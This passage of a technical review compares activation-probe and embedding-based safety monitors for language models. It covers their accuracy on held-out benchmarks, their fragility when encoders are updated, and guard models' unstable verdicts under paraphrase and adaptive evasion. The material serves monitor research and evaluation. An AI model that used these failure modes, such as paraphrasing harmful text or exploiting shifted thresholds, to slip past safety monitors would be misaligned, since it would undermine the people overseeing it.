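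Unlabelled examples worked less well than the formula suggests. When Kadadekar subtracted the mean of a separate unlabelled sample, AUC was 0.563 to 0.710 if 29% to 57% of the sample was harmful, but 0.460 to 0.563 if only 5% was. The formula accounts for the lower AUC, since at π = 0.05 the useful part of the difference is only a twentieth of the distance between the class means. The safe means of the two samples differed by 0.6 to 1.4 times that distance, because the samples contained different mixtures of texts. With a reference set of 80 to 634 labelled harmful answers, AUC was 0.571 to 0.791.

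The data used to compute the means also matter. Kadadekar computed the difference of means on one collection and tested it on another, for all pairs of collections and all four encoders. AUC stayed above chance in all 24 tests but ranged from 0.532 to 0.698. On Aegis, AUC was 0.548 to 0.682 with means from the other collections, compared with 0.754 to 0.793 with Aegis's own means. On BeaverTails, the means from PKU-SafeRLHF worked slightly better than BeaverTails' own, possibly because the PKU-SafeRLHF training set was twice as large.

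### Three margins from the same hidden states

In Kadadekar's tests, a trained linear classifier beat the difference of means whenever the training and test data came from the same collection. Sim and Park examined whether that advantage survives on new kinds of prompts. They took the hidden state h of a prompt's last token at every layer and computed three margins, each positive on the safe side:

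- The centroid margin is ‖h − μₕ‖ − ‖h − μₛ‖, the distance to the harmful mean minus the distance to the safe mean.
- The neighbour margin is the average cosine distance to the eight nearest harmful training prompts minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones.
- The linear margin is the score w·z + b of a logistic regression, where z is the hidden state after standardising each coordinate.

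If h is (2, 3), the harmful mean is (5, 7) and the safe mean is (2, 1), then h is 5 from the harmful mean and 2 from the safe mean, so the centroid margin is 5 − 2 = 3. The margin is zero on the flat boundary halfway between the means, so the centroid rule makes the same decisions as a difference-of-means rule with its threshold at their midpoint.

For each margin, Sim and Park computed 13 numbers that summarise how it changed across the layers, such as its lowest value and the share of layers where it fell on the harmful side. They trained a small classifier on these numbers and named the version with all three margins Geometry-Lite. They also built two simpler monitors that differ from each other only in how they score each layer. One projects the hidden state onto the difference between the class means, and the other uses the trained linear boundary. Both combine the layers' scores with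 a logistic regression, so even the class-mean monitor has some trained weights.

When the training and test prompts came from the same seven benchmarks, the optimised boundary outperformed the class-mean monitor with all nine language models. Its average AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.911 for the class-mean monitor. At a false positive rate of 5%, the optimised boundary caught 74.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 57.4% for the class-mean monitor. At 1%, the figures were 38.5% and 28.0%.

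### Results on held-out benchmarks

The optimised boundary's advantage disappeared when Sim and Park trained the monitors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The table shows the AUC of the two simpler monitors, averaged over the nine models.

| Held-out benchmark | Class means | Optimised boundary |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
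| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Before comparing methods, Sim and Park designated BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as the hard benchmarks. They also tested monitors that used only one of the three margins. The next table compares the AUC on the hard benchmarks after training on all seven benchmarks and after training on all but the one being tested. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts caught on the excluded benchmark at a 5% false positive rate.

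| Margin | AUC, benchmark included | AUC, benchmark excluded | Caught, benchmark excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Linear | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| Neighbour | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |

The two AUC columns are only roughly comparable, because the first pools the three benchmarks and the second averages their separate results. Even so, the centroid monitor's AUC did not fall, while the linear and neighbour monitors lost 0.056 and 0.069. All three use the same hidden states, so no measure computed from those states alone could have predicted all three results. The neighbour monitor lost the most, and Khatri's nearest-neighbour lists were also less stable than probes under numerical noise.

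The centroid monitor's lead on new data is less general than the averages suggest. In the comparison of the two simpler monitors, it led the optimised boundary by 0.078 on ToxicChat and 0.006 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but trailed by 0.034 on BeaverTails, the benchmark with the lowest AUC. Without ToxicChat, the optimised boundary would have the higher average on the hard benchmarks.

Which monitor did better depended far more on the benchmark than on the language model. The nine models came from three families and had between about 1 and 70 billion parameters. With all nine, the class means did better on ToxicChat and JBB-Behaviors, and the optimised boundary did better on DoNotAnswer. Knowing a particular model's geometry would have helped little in choosing between the two rules.

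Combining the rules didn't prevent the loss either. Adding the neighbour and linear margins to the centroid margin lowered the AUC on the excluded hard benchmarks from 0.837 to 0.821. The final classifier learned how much to rely on each margin from the training benchmarks, where the less stable margins looked better.

### Accuracy, margins and shifted data

Sim and Park's results resemble the trade-off in the two-Gaussian model, where the most accurate rule had the smaller margin and the difference of means overtook it after a modest displacement. But a new benchmark changes the data differently from an adversary. In the earlier example, the optimal rule relied mainly on the second feature, whose variance was low, and the difference of means relied mainly on the first, whose variance was high. Suppose that on a new benchmark only one of the two features still separates harmful from safe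 texts. The AUCs are then as follows:

| Features that separate the classes | Optimal rule | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in training | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Only the first | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.51 |

If the low-variance feature stops working, the optimal rule loses most of its accuracy and the difference of means is almost unaffected, as on ToxicChat. If the high-variance feature stops working, the optimal rule keeps most of its accuracy and the difference of means falls almost to chance, so the optimal rule's lead grows, as it did on DoNotAnswer. The model therefore predicts only that the two rules depend on different features, not that class means will always hold up better under a shift.

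An adversary can exploit the optimal rule's smaller margin by moving embeddings in the worst direction for that rule. A benchmark shift doesn't depend on the monitor's weights, so it may harm either rule. Sim and Park's results are compatible with the prediction about adversaries but don't test it. Testing it would require rewording harmful prompts to evade each rule separately and comparing the evasion rates.

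An appendix to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of directions that includes both rules. For a direction v, let R² be the squared correlation between the projections onto v and the class labels, and let V be the variance of those projections. Each member of the family maximises R²·V^γ for some γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the most accurate linear rule, and γ = 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows, the direction approaches the first principal component, which ignores the labels.

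Fel and colleagues tested this family on image classifiers, not on safety monitors. They penalised classifiers of bird photographs for relying on the background, and varied the direction that represented the background. Accuracy on the worst group of images was only about 61% to 63% with γ = 0, and was highest with γ between 1 and 2. The experiment compared directions for a training penalty, but for detecting a concept they consider the γ = 0 direction the natural choice. A monitor's developer could still choose γ by the monitor's performance on held-out benchmarks.

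### Other tests of probes on new data

Changing the decision rule sometimes makes little difference. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers to detect unsafe prompts from the same frozen activations: a logistic regression and a support vector machine, which is fitted to separate the classes by a wide margin. On four text encoders, the two classifiers' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) differed by at most 0.059. With BERT, the logistic regression's score varied by 0.25 between domains. Both rules were optimised, and each was trained and tested within one domain, so the comparison doesn't show how either would respond to a shift.

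*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how dataset shift affects detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin tested probes on each of 18 datasets after training them on the other 17. The AUC of a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B activations fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the unseen datasets. A small neural network on the same activations reached only 0.841 on those datasets.

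Fomin also tested a rule that compares the Mahalanobis distances to the two class means. This distance divides by the variance in each direction. The rule's accuracy on unseen datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. If both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, comparing the squared distances gives a linear rule with weights Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means. This is the optimal rule of the two-Gaussian model, not the difference of means, so the result does not necessarily contradict Sim and Park. The Mahalanobis rule also raised fewer false alarms on all five datasets of harmless prompts, so part of its lower accuracy may reflect a stricter threshold rather than a worse ranking.

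Probes can lose accuracy on new datasets because they learn to recognise the datasets themselves. Fomin found that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered overall accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the 16 directions also raised detection by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected instructions and lowered it by 34.4 points on another, so these directions also carried information about attacks. *False Sense of Security* (2026) likewise links such probes' poor generalisation to their dependence on patterns in the training data.

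Changing the encoder can also make a large difference, even when the decision rule stays the same. In Fomin's tests, logistic regression caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen dataset, InjecAgent, when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated Fomin's procedure with 29 datasets and several probe designs. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of unseen dataset (a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30) than with the probe design. More complex probes did better on average, but on InjecAgent the linear probe caught the most attacks and one of the more complex probes caught the fewest.

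Results for other concepts are similarly mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on medical questions written in different styles. The two rules performed about equally except on clinical notes, whose shorthand was furthest from the textbook prose used for training. There, the difference of means had a higher AUC in all four language models, by 0.070 on average. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), however, a rule with weights Σ⁻¹Δ beat the difference of means on held-out examples of various concepts, by 0.002 on easy concepts and 0.117 on hard ones. Optimised rules also won in Sim and Park's tests when the test data were held-out examples rather than a new benchmark.

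A rule that ranks new texts well can still fail at its old threshold. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the unseen datasets, even though the encoder and training procedure were the same. An operator would need labelled examples of the new data to find the best threshold for it.

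## Tests in which the encoder changes

A monitor can also fail on unchanged texts if a developer updates the encoder but not the monitor, because the monitor then applies its old weights and threshold to new embeddings. Researchers have studied this by altering embeddings artificially and by running monitors on models that had changed. Most of these studies tested safety monitors, and none tested retrieval models.

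### A simulated collapse

Sahoo and colleagues report the most severe failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regressions to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models. Each embedding was the hidden state of the comment's last token, rescaled to length one. They then altered only the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments to imitate an encoder update. They increased the size of the change, σ, in steps from 0 to at most 0.15.

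The classifiers had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 on unaltered embeddings. They lost less than 5% of it while σ was below 0.01, but at 0.028 the AUC was 0.4975, and it stayed near chance for larger changes. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone could easily miss the failure. The paper gives the share of errors made with more than 80% confidence as 72%. (Its other figures, an accuracy of 51.7% and confident errors on 38.4% of all comments, imply about 80%.)

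The instruction-tuned model separated the two classes less well than the base model, with a Fisher ratio of 3.12 against 4.23 and a silhouette score of 0.198 against 0.245. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes a model harder to monitor. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of training from that of size. It is also weak evidence on whether separability predicts fragility, because the classifiers lost 41.2% and 39.2% of their AUC and both ended near chance, so the size of each loss depends mostly on the starting AUC.

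### Checking the collapse against its equations

Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but they simulated three kinds of change, and σ means something different in each.

| Change at σ = 0.02 | Length of the change | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in every coordinate | 0.60 | 31° |
| The same vector added to every embedding | 0.02 | at most 1.1° |
| Partial rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° |

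Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. With σ = 0.02 and 896 dimensions, the squares of these numbers add up to about 896 × 0.02² = 0.36, so the noise has a length of about 0.60. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so it turns the embedding by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees. The angle may have been larger for the instruction-tuned model. Sahoo and colleagues list its width as 1,024 dimensions, but Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a study of moving probes between models, give 2,560 for Qwen3-4B. At that width, the noise would be about as long as the embedding, and the angle would be about 45 degrees.

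Adding one fixed vector v to every embedding should barely affect the AUC. A linear classifier's score becomes w·(z + σv) + b = w·z + b + σ(w·v), and the last term is the same for every text, so the ranking doesn't change. Rescaling to length one afterwards makes little difference, because the vector changes all the lengths by nearly the same small factor. Many texts could cross the old threshold, which would lower accuracy but not AUC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of change reduced the AUC to roughly 0.46 to 0.52 at the largest magnitude. The equations as written can't produce that result for the fixed vector. Either the experiment applied a different change or an error affected the result, and finding out which would require the code.

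The partial rotation replaces z with cos θ·z + sin θ·Qz, where Q is a random matrix that preserves lengths and θ is σ times 90 degrees. The score then contains an extra term, sin θ(w·Qz), which behaves like noise with sin²θ times the variance of an average direction. Even at σ = 0.15, the angle is only 13.5 degrees, and the AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.55 only if the classifier relied on a direction with about 1,800 times less variance than average. The variance of hidden states can be that uneven across directions, but a classifier that depended so heavily on the low-variance ones would be unusual.

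The paper's own explanation doesn't account for the collapse either. Sahoo and colleagues assume a typical score of 1 and a weight vector of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/(dσ²) = 2.79 and place the limit of reliable classification at about 3. But at a ratio of 2.79, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.60, which changes the verdict on only about 5% of texts with a score of 1. If the two classes had average scores of 1 and −1, this noise would lower an initial AUC of 0.90 only to 0.87.

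### Where anisotropy enters

Gaussian noise does more damage when the embeddings are more crowded together. If their average cosine similarity is 0.8, their total variance is only 0.2, while the noise has a variance of 0.36. If both are spread evenly over all directions and the AUC starts at 0.90, the noise lowers it to 0.78. Under the same assumptions, the noise lowers the AUC only to 0.86 in a space with an average cosine of 0 and a total variance of 1.

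An even spread therefore can't produce a collapse to chance, even in the crowded space. For the AUC to fall to 0.55 there, the classifier would have to rely on a direction with about 60 times less variance than average. That is plausible for a weakly regularised classifier, so the collapse under Gaussian noise may be real. If so, it happens under a change of at least 31 degrees, not 1 degree.

This calculation is not evidence that real updates do more harm to monitors on crowded encoders. The simulation moves embeddings by the same distance in every space, while a real update might move crowded embeddings less. It also moves each text's embedding independently. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may produce a different kind of drift.

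### Real numerical noise

Khatri's tests of sentiment and spam probes under different batch sizes and precisions involve changes closer to 1 degree. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by a median of about 1% of their length, which can turn them by at most 0.6 degrees. These shifts changed 0.14% of the probes' verdicts, compared with 0.076% over all combinations of settings, and the AUC hardly changed. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size changed none of the verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

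The noise was harmless partly because it was small. For embeddings of length one with an average cosine of 0.8, noise with 1% of their length has a variance of 0.0001, or one two-thousandth of the embeddings' total variance. The noise's direction probably helped too, because it was largest along the directions in which the activations varied most (rank correlation 0.88) and so disturbed low-variance directions less than Gaussian noise of the same length would.

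Numerical noise mattered much more once a model had begun generating text. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. In bfloat16, changing the batch size had changed the output for 25% of texts by the twentieth generated token. At that position, across all settings, probes changed 12.9% of their verdicts where the generated text had diverged and 0.15% where it had stayed the same. A monitor that reads answers may therefore flag a conversation on one run and pass it on the next because the model wrote something different, not because the monitor's boundary is fragile.

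Lists of nearest neighbours were less stable than the probes. Khatri compared each text's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct texts in the two lists. In bfloat16 this overlap was 0.95 at the end of the prompt. A text that loses one of its ten neighbours has an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so if no text lost more than one, about a quarter of them lost one. Khatri did not test a neighbour-based monitor, and the effect on one would depend on its rule. A filter that compares only the largest cosine with a threshold might be barely affected, because neighbours that swap places have almost the same cosine, but a rule that counts the labels of the nearest examples could give a different result.

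### Quantisation, fine-tuning and new versions

Developers change models far more than this when they release a new version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models and kept the probes frozen through twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little harm: the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 cases. It fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with small sets of added weights. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still in the models but the frozen probes no longer detected it.

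The outcome also depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected private information, 36% for probes that detected harmful prompts, and only 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. All these probes read the same layers of the same two models, so a single number for each encoder could not have explained these differences.

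A large change in direction need not harm a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and two successors of each, an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained on a stronger model's answers. The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, where safe prompts also contain alarming words, the AUC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the turn did not predict the change.

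Tsatsos also calculated how much separation between the two classes' scores a frozen probe should lose when the direction separating the classes turns by an angle θ. If the classes form round clouds of equal size, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Some of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

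The probes still worked on the distilled models, in sharp contrast to the simulated collapse. Activations for the same prompt had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the base model, or angles of 16 to 38 degrees. That is about as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 moves an embedding in 896 dimensions. Movement that many texts share, or that isn't along the probe's direction, does much less harm than independent noise of the same size.

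An update that moves the embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts in the same way can still make the old threshold useless. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim ran 18 tests of frozen safety probes on 16 updates between public models. Before each update, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. It fell by more than half in another test, where the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% while the AUC went only from 0.978 to 0.973.

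Most of these shifts came from a change in the average and spread of the scores. For the nine tests in the first half of the study, Shire and Kim reset each threshold by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model, which brought the false positive rate back to about 1%. Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, but it can't restore a ranking that the update has damaged.

By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes went stale, whereas nearly half of Duan's did after fine-tuning. The two studies used different updates and different probes. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and tested six fixed layers. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts, chose the layer with the best AUC before the update, and selected strong penalties on large weights. When they weakened the penalty, the largest loss of AUC at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. Probe training therefore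 seems to explain part of the difference in results.

### What CKA measures

A developer who has both versions of an encoder can compare their geometry directly. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two encoders arrange the same texts in a similar way. To calculate the linear version:

1. Embed the same texts with both encoders and subtract each encoder's mean.
2. For every pair of texts i and j, including each text paired with itself, compute the dot product Kᵢⱼ in the first space and Lᵢⱼ in the second.
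3. Take the cosine between the two lists of dot products: CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common. Rotating all the embeddings, shifting them together or doubling their lengths leaves CKA at 1, although any of these changes may make a frozen probe or its threshold fail.

CKA can also stay high when an update destroys the information a monitor needs, because directions with high variance dominate the dot products. For example, suppose four texts have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 2), and the first text is harmful while the second is safe. If an update moves the first two embeddings to (3.5, 3.5) and leaves the others unchanged, no decision rule can tell those two texts apart from their embeddings, but CKA between the old and new embeddings is √(81/82) ≈ 0.994.

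Tests on real updates show a similar weakness. Between two versions of Llama 3, Shire and Kim measured a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, but the probe's false positive rate roughly tripled. Khatri measured a CKA of at least 0.995 for numerical noise that hardly affected probes. Raju's comparisons of embeddings before and after a change closely tracked the loss of accuracy, but that change was random noise, which affects every direction.

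### Fine-tuned guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues took a more favourable view of CKA in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They studied three guard models, language models that classify requests as harmful or harmless. Each model computes its own verdict from the text, so these are not embedding-based monitors, but the same question applies to their hidden states.

The researchers fine-tuned each guard model on 2,000 ordinary instructions with no harmful content. They then repeated the training with a penalty on movement along 32 directions chosen to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. "Drift" in the table is the average distance the last layer's activations moved along those directions. The Fisher score is the distance between the class means divided by the sum of the average spreads, so it differs slightly from the Fisher ratio used earlier.

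| Model | Version | Refusals | Drift | Fisher score | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 48.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 75% | 30.4 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5% | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 46.0 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 25% | 38.0 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
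| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 17.2 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 20% | 17.2 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour more reliably than drift does. The results for Granite Guardian support this best. With the penalty, its activations still moved a long way, but the arrangement of the prompts stayed nearly the same and the model kept most of its refusals. The results for WildGuard fit less well, since its Fisher score rose while its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%.

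Across the six fine-tuned versions, the rank correlation with the refusal rate is 0.82 for CKA, 0.37 for the Fisher score and −0.37 for drift, so the Fisher score did no better than drift. When the outcome is the change in refusals from the original model, the correlation for CKA falls to 0.33, and those for drift and for the change in the Fisher score are both below 0.1. All of these figures are weak evidence because they come from only six versions of three models.

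The refusal rates are also rough. Each comes from 20 harmful prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by five percentage points. The researchers identified refusals by keywords, a method poorly suited to models built to output a classification, which probably explains why the original Llama Guard "refused" only 5% of the time. Granite Guardian's zeros seem to reflect a general breakdown that almost any measure would detect. After fine-tuning, the model represented harmful and harmless prompts almost identically and gave incoherent answers to all 20 prompts.

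Other work also questions whether a few directions can represent safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe et al. found that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour in five open models also strengthen generally useful behaviour. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that tests for altered safety training by measuring the separation between harmful and harmless content. The tool classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly, but some alterations left the separation intact.

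The direction in which embeddings move affects a frozen probe more than the distance they move. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. In standardised coordinates, the average harmless prompt moved 29 units after the general training and 51 after the safety training. Along the probe's direction, however, it moved only about 0.04 units after the general training and 2.1 after the safety training. The false positive rate rose to at most 1.6 times its target at any layer after the general training, but to 21 times after the safety training.

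### Predicting the damage before an update

CKA, drift and movement along a probe's direction all require the updated model, so they can detect damage but not forecast it. Duan tested forecasting by training models to predict each probe's change in AUC from information available before the update. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes as Duan added more information.

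| Information used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model, layer, type of update and what the probe detects | 0.669 |
| Also the probe's clean performance | 0.678 |
| Also quantities derived from these | 0.681 |
| Also geometry | 0.703 |

The geometric features included the distance between the class means, the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, the length of the probe's weight vector and its margins on the training data. They improved the forecast more than clean performance did, but only by 0.022. Duan gives no interval for that gain, and the features also included the entropy of the probe's scores, which is not a property of the embedding space. The tests covered only two models, and Duan did not try average cosine similarity or IsoScore as predictors. The type of update and the probe's target were far more useful for the forecast than the geometry.

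Alpman and Altun's results point to a more specific property, which is how much a probe relies on low-variance directions. They moved probes between six language models after aligning each pair with a rotation fitted to 600 unlabelled sentences. The probes had weights proportional to [(1 − γ)Σ + γvI]⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, v is its average variance, I is the identity matrix and Δ is the difference between the class means. At γ = 0, this is the most accurate rule under the two-Gaussian model, and it gives low-variance directions large weights. At γ = 1, the weights are proportional to the difference between the means.

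On the first four models, probes transferred better as γ rose. On XSTest, the AUC after transfer increased from 0.866 at γ = 0.001 to 0.970 at γ = 1. On TruthfulQA, a set of true and false statements, it increased from 0.602 to 0.824. Raising γ from 0.9 to 1 on TruthfulQA lowered the AUC of probes trained and tested on the same model from 0.932 to 0.873 but still slightly improved transfer. High-variance directions matched better between models than low-variance ones, which helps explain the improvement in transfer.

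Aligning two models' activations more closely did not make probes transfer better. Alpman and Altun tried five more flexible alignment methods, all of which brought the models' activations on the unlabelled sentences closer together than the rotation did (average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60). But with these methods the difference-of-means probes had an AUC of only 0.81 to 0.85 over four tasks, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Most of the flexible methods shrank low-variance directions to fit the sentences better, and some of those directions carried information that the probes used.

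Before an encoder update, an operator could use a probe's weights and the covariance of its training data to measure how much the probe relies on low-variance directions. Alpman and Altun did not test whether this measurement predicts how well a probe transfers. They changed the probe's rule and observed the effect on transfer, and they moved probes between different models rather than between successive versions of one model.

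## Adversarial tests of monitors and of detectors that use geometry

Researchers have tested several safety monitors on texts that were reworded or altered to evade them, but these tests almost never record the geometry of the embeddings. Only one of the safety tests described here measured class separability, and it covered three encoders but measured evasion with only one of them. Some detectors use geometry directly, treating an embedding's unusual position as a sign of manipulation. These detectors more often protect image models and retrieval systems than screen harmful text.

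### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

A fixed test uses the same altered texts however the monitor responds. In an adaptive test, the tester uses the monitor's verdicts, scores or internal workings to look for altered texts the monitor will miss.

Suppose a harmful text has several versions that serve the same purpose, and a monitor flags any version with a positive score. A fixed test checks one version of each text. A thorough adaptive test checks the version with the lowest score, so it finds an evasion rate at least as high. If a monitor misses each version 5% of the time and the misses are independent, it misses at least one of 20 versions with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Real misses are correlated, which narrows the gap between the two tests, but a tester who learns from each response can widen it again.

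An adaptive test can also overstate robustness, because a poor search may miss versions that would have evaded detection. Its result is therefore a lower limit on the evasion rate. Fixed tests are still useful for exposing weaknesses, such as the Gemini probe's failure on very long prompts.

Published results vary widely even for ordinary text classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects tests of detectors for hate speech, spam and misinformation. Rewritten sentences evaded one misinformation detector in 15.7% of cases and one hate speech detector in 90.7%. Changes to the texts reduced another hate speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, which means it misclassified about 86% of the texts it had originally got right. The tests differ in task, detector and type of change, and the paper lists no geometric property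 that might explain the variation in results.

### Guard models under paraphrase

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested how six guard models respond to reworded answers. Each guard reads an answer and outputs the probability that it is safe. The guards are safety monitors, but they are not embedding-based. In this fixed test, another language model paraphrased the answers without trying to evade the guards.

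The guards' "unsafe" verdicts were unstable under paraphrasing. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard confidently rated unsafe (a safety probability of at most 0.25) had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Fewer than 1% of answers confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe.

These figures count a whole set of paraphrases if even one changes the verdict, so they are not evasion rates for single texts. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 54% of sets of 15 would count. The groups of unsafe answers may also have been very small, since 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32.

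Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One turned "Don't let anyone in" into an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, which is a more innocent request. A guard that changes its verdict in such a case may be right. The same model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they were equivalent to the originals. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the cutoff chosen for equivalence. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92% but found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

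Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer nearly the same score. Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe", and a guard that labels every answer safe is perfectly consistent. They preferred a target that depends on how the safety scores are spread. It is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th if the spread is roughly symmetric.

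With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell by between 45% and 81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and fell slightly for the sixth. Both ShieldGemma guards still scored only 49%, about the same as random guessing between the two labels, so their greater consistency is of little use.

The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Changes from unsafe to safe became rarer for all six guards, but changes from safe to unsafe became more common for three, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% for one guard. The training therefore probably made some guards more likely to label unusual wording unsafe, rather than better at recognising when the meaning was unchanged.

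Pinneri and Louizos also suggest that calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies, makes verdicts more consistent. After they divided the log-odds by a constant, the rate of changed verdicts on ambiguous answers fell from 50% to 3% for the ShieldGemma guards. But this division can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't change any verdict. It only changes which answers count as ambiguous. Pinneri and Louizos did not compare the changed verdicts with any geometric property of the guards' hidden states.

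### Reflex-Guard on unseen sources

Ahmed and colleagues trained Reflex-Guard's classifiers on harmful prompts from one collection and tested them on three others. The best classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts at its default threshold, which looks like strong performance on data that differ from the training set.

The test is easier than it appears because the harmless prompts used for training and testing all came from the same collection. A classifier could do well partly by recognising that collection's style, as Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts seem to have done with their datasets, so the false alarm rate on other harmless text is unknown. The harmful test prompts were also less varied than they might seem, since 1,600 of them were made from only 415 originals.

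The tests on disguised prompts also used a fixed set of prompts. Reflex-Guard caught every prompt in one family when a preprocessing step restored the text before encoding, but only 7% without that step. Most of that success therefore comes from the preprocessing rather than the geometry of the embeddings.

For the family that the monitor caught only after its threshold was lowered to 0.03, detection was 58% at 0.05 and zero at 0.07. The prompts had almost identical scores, so a small change in the threshold decided whether the monitor caught all of them or none. Ahmed and colleagues found the successful threshold on the same 60 prompts they used to report its success, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would catch a new family at that threshold. They also report that most of the scores lay between 0.019 and 0.023, which is inconsistent with a threshold of 0.03 catching every prompt.

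Ahmed and colleagues attribute the classifiers' accuracy to the distance between the average harmful and harmless embeddings, but they infer that distance from the accuracy and do not report its value. They also do not test the classifiers against an adversary who knows the encoder or classifier.

### HyPE and a monitor based on vector length

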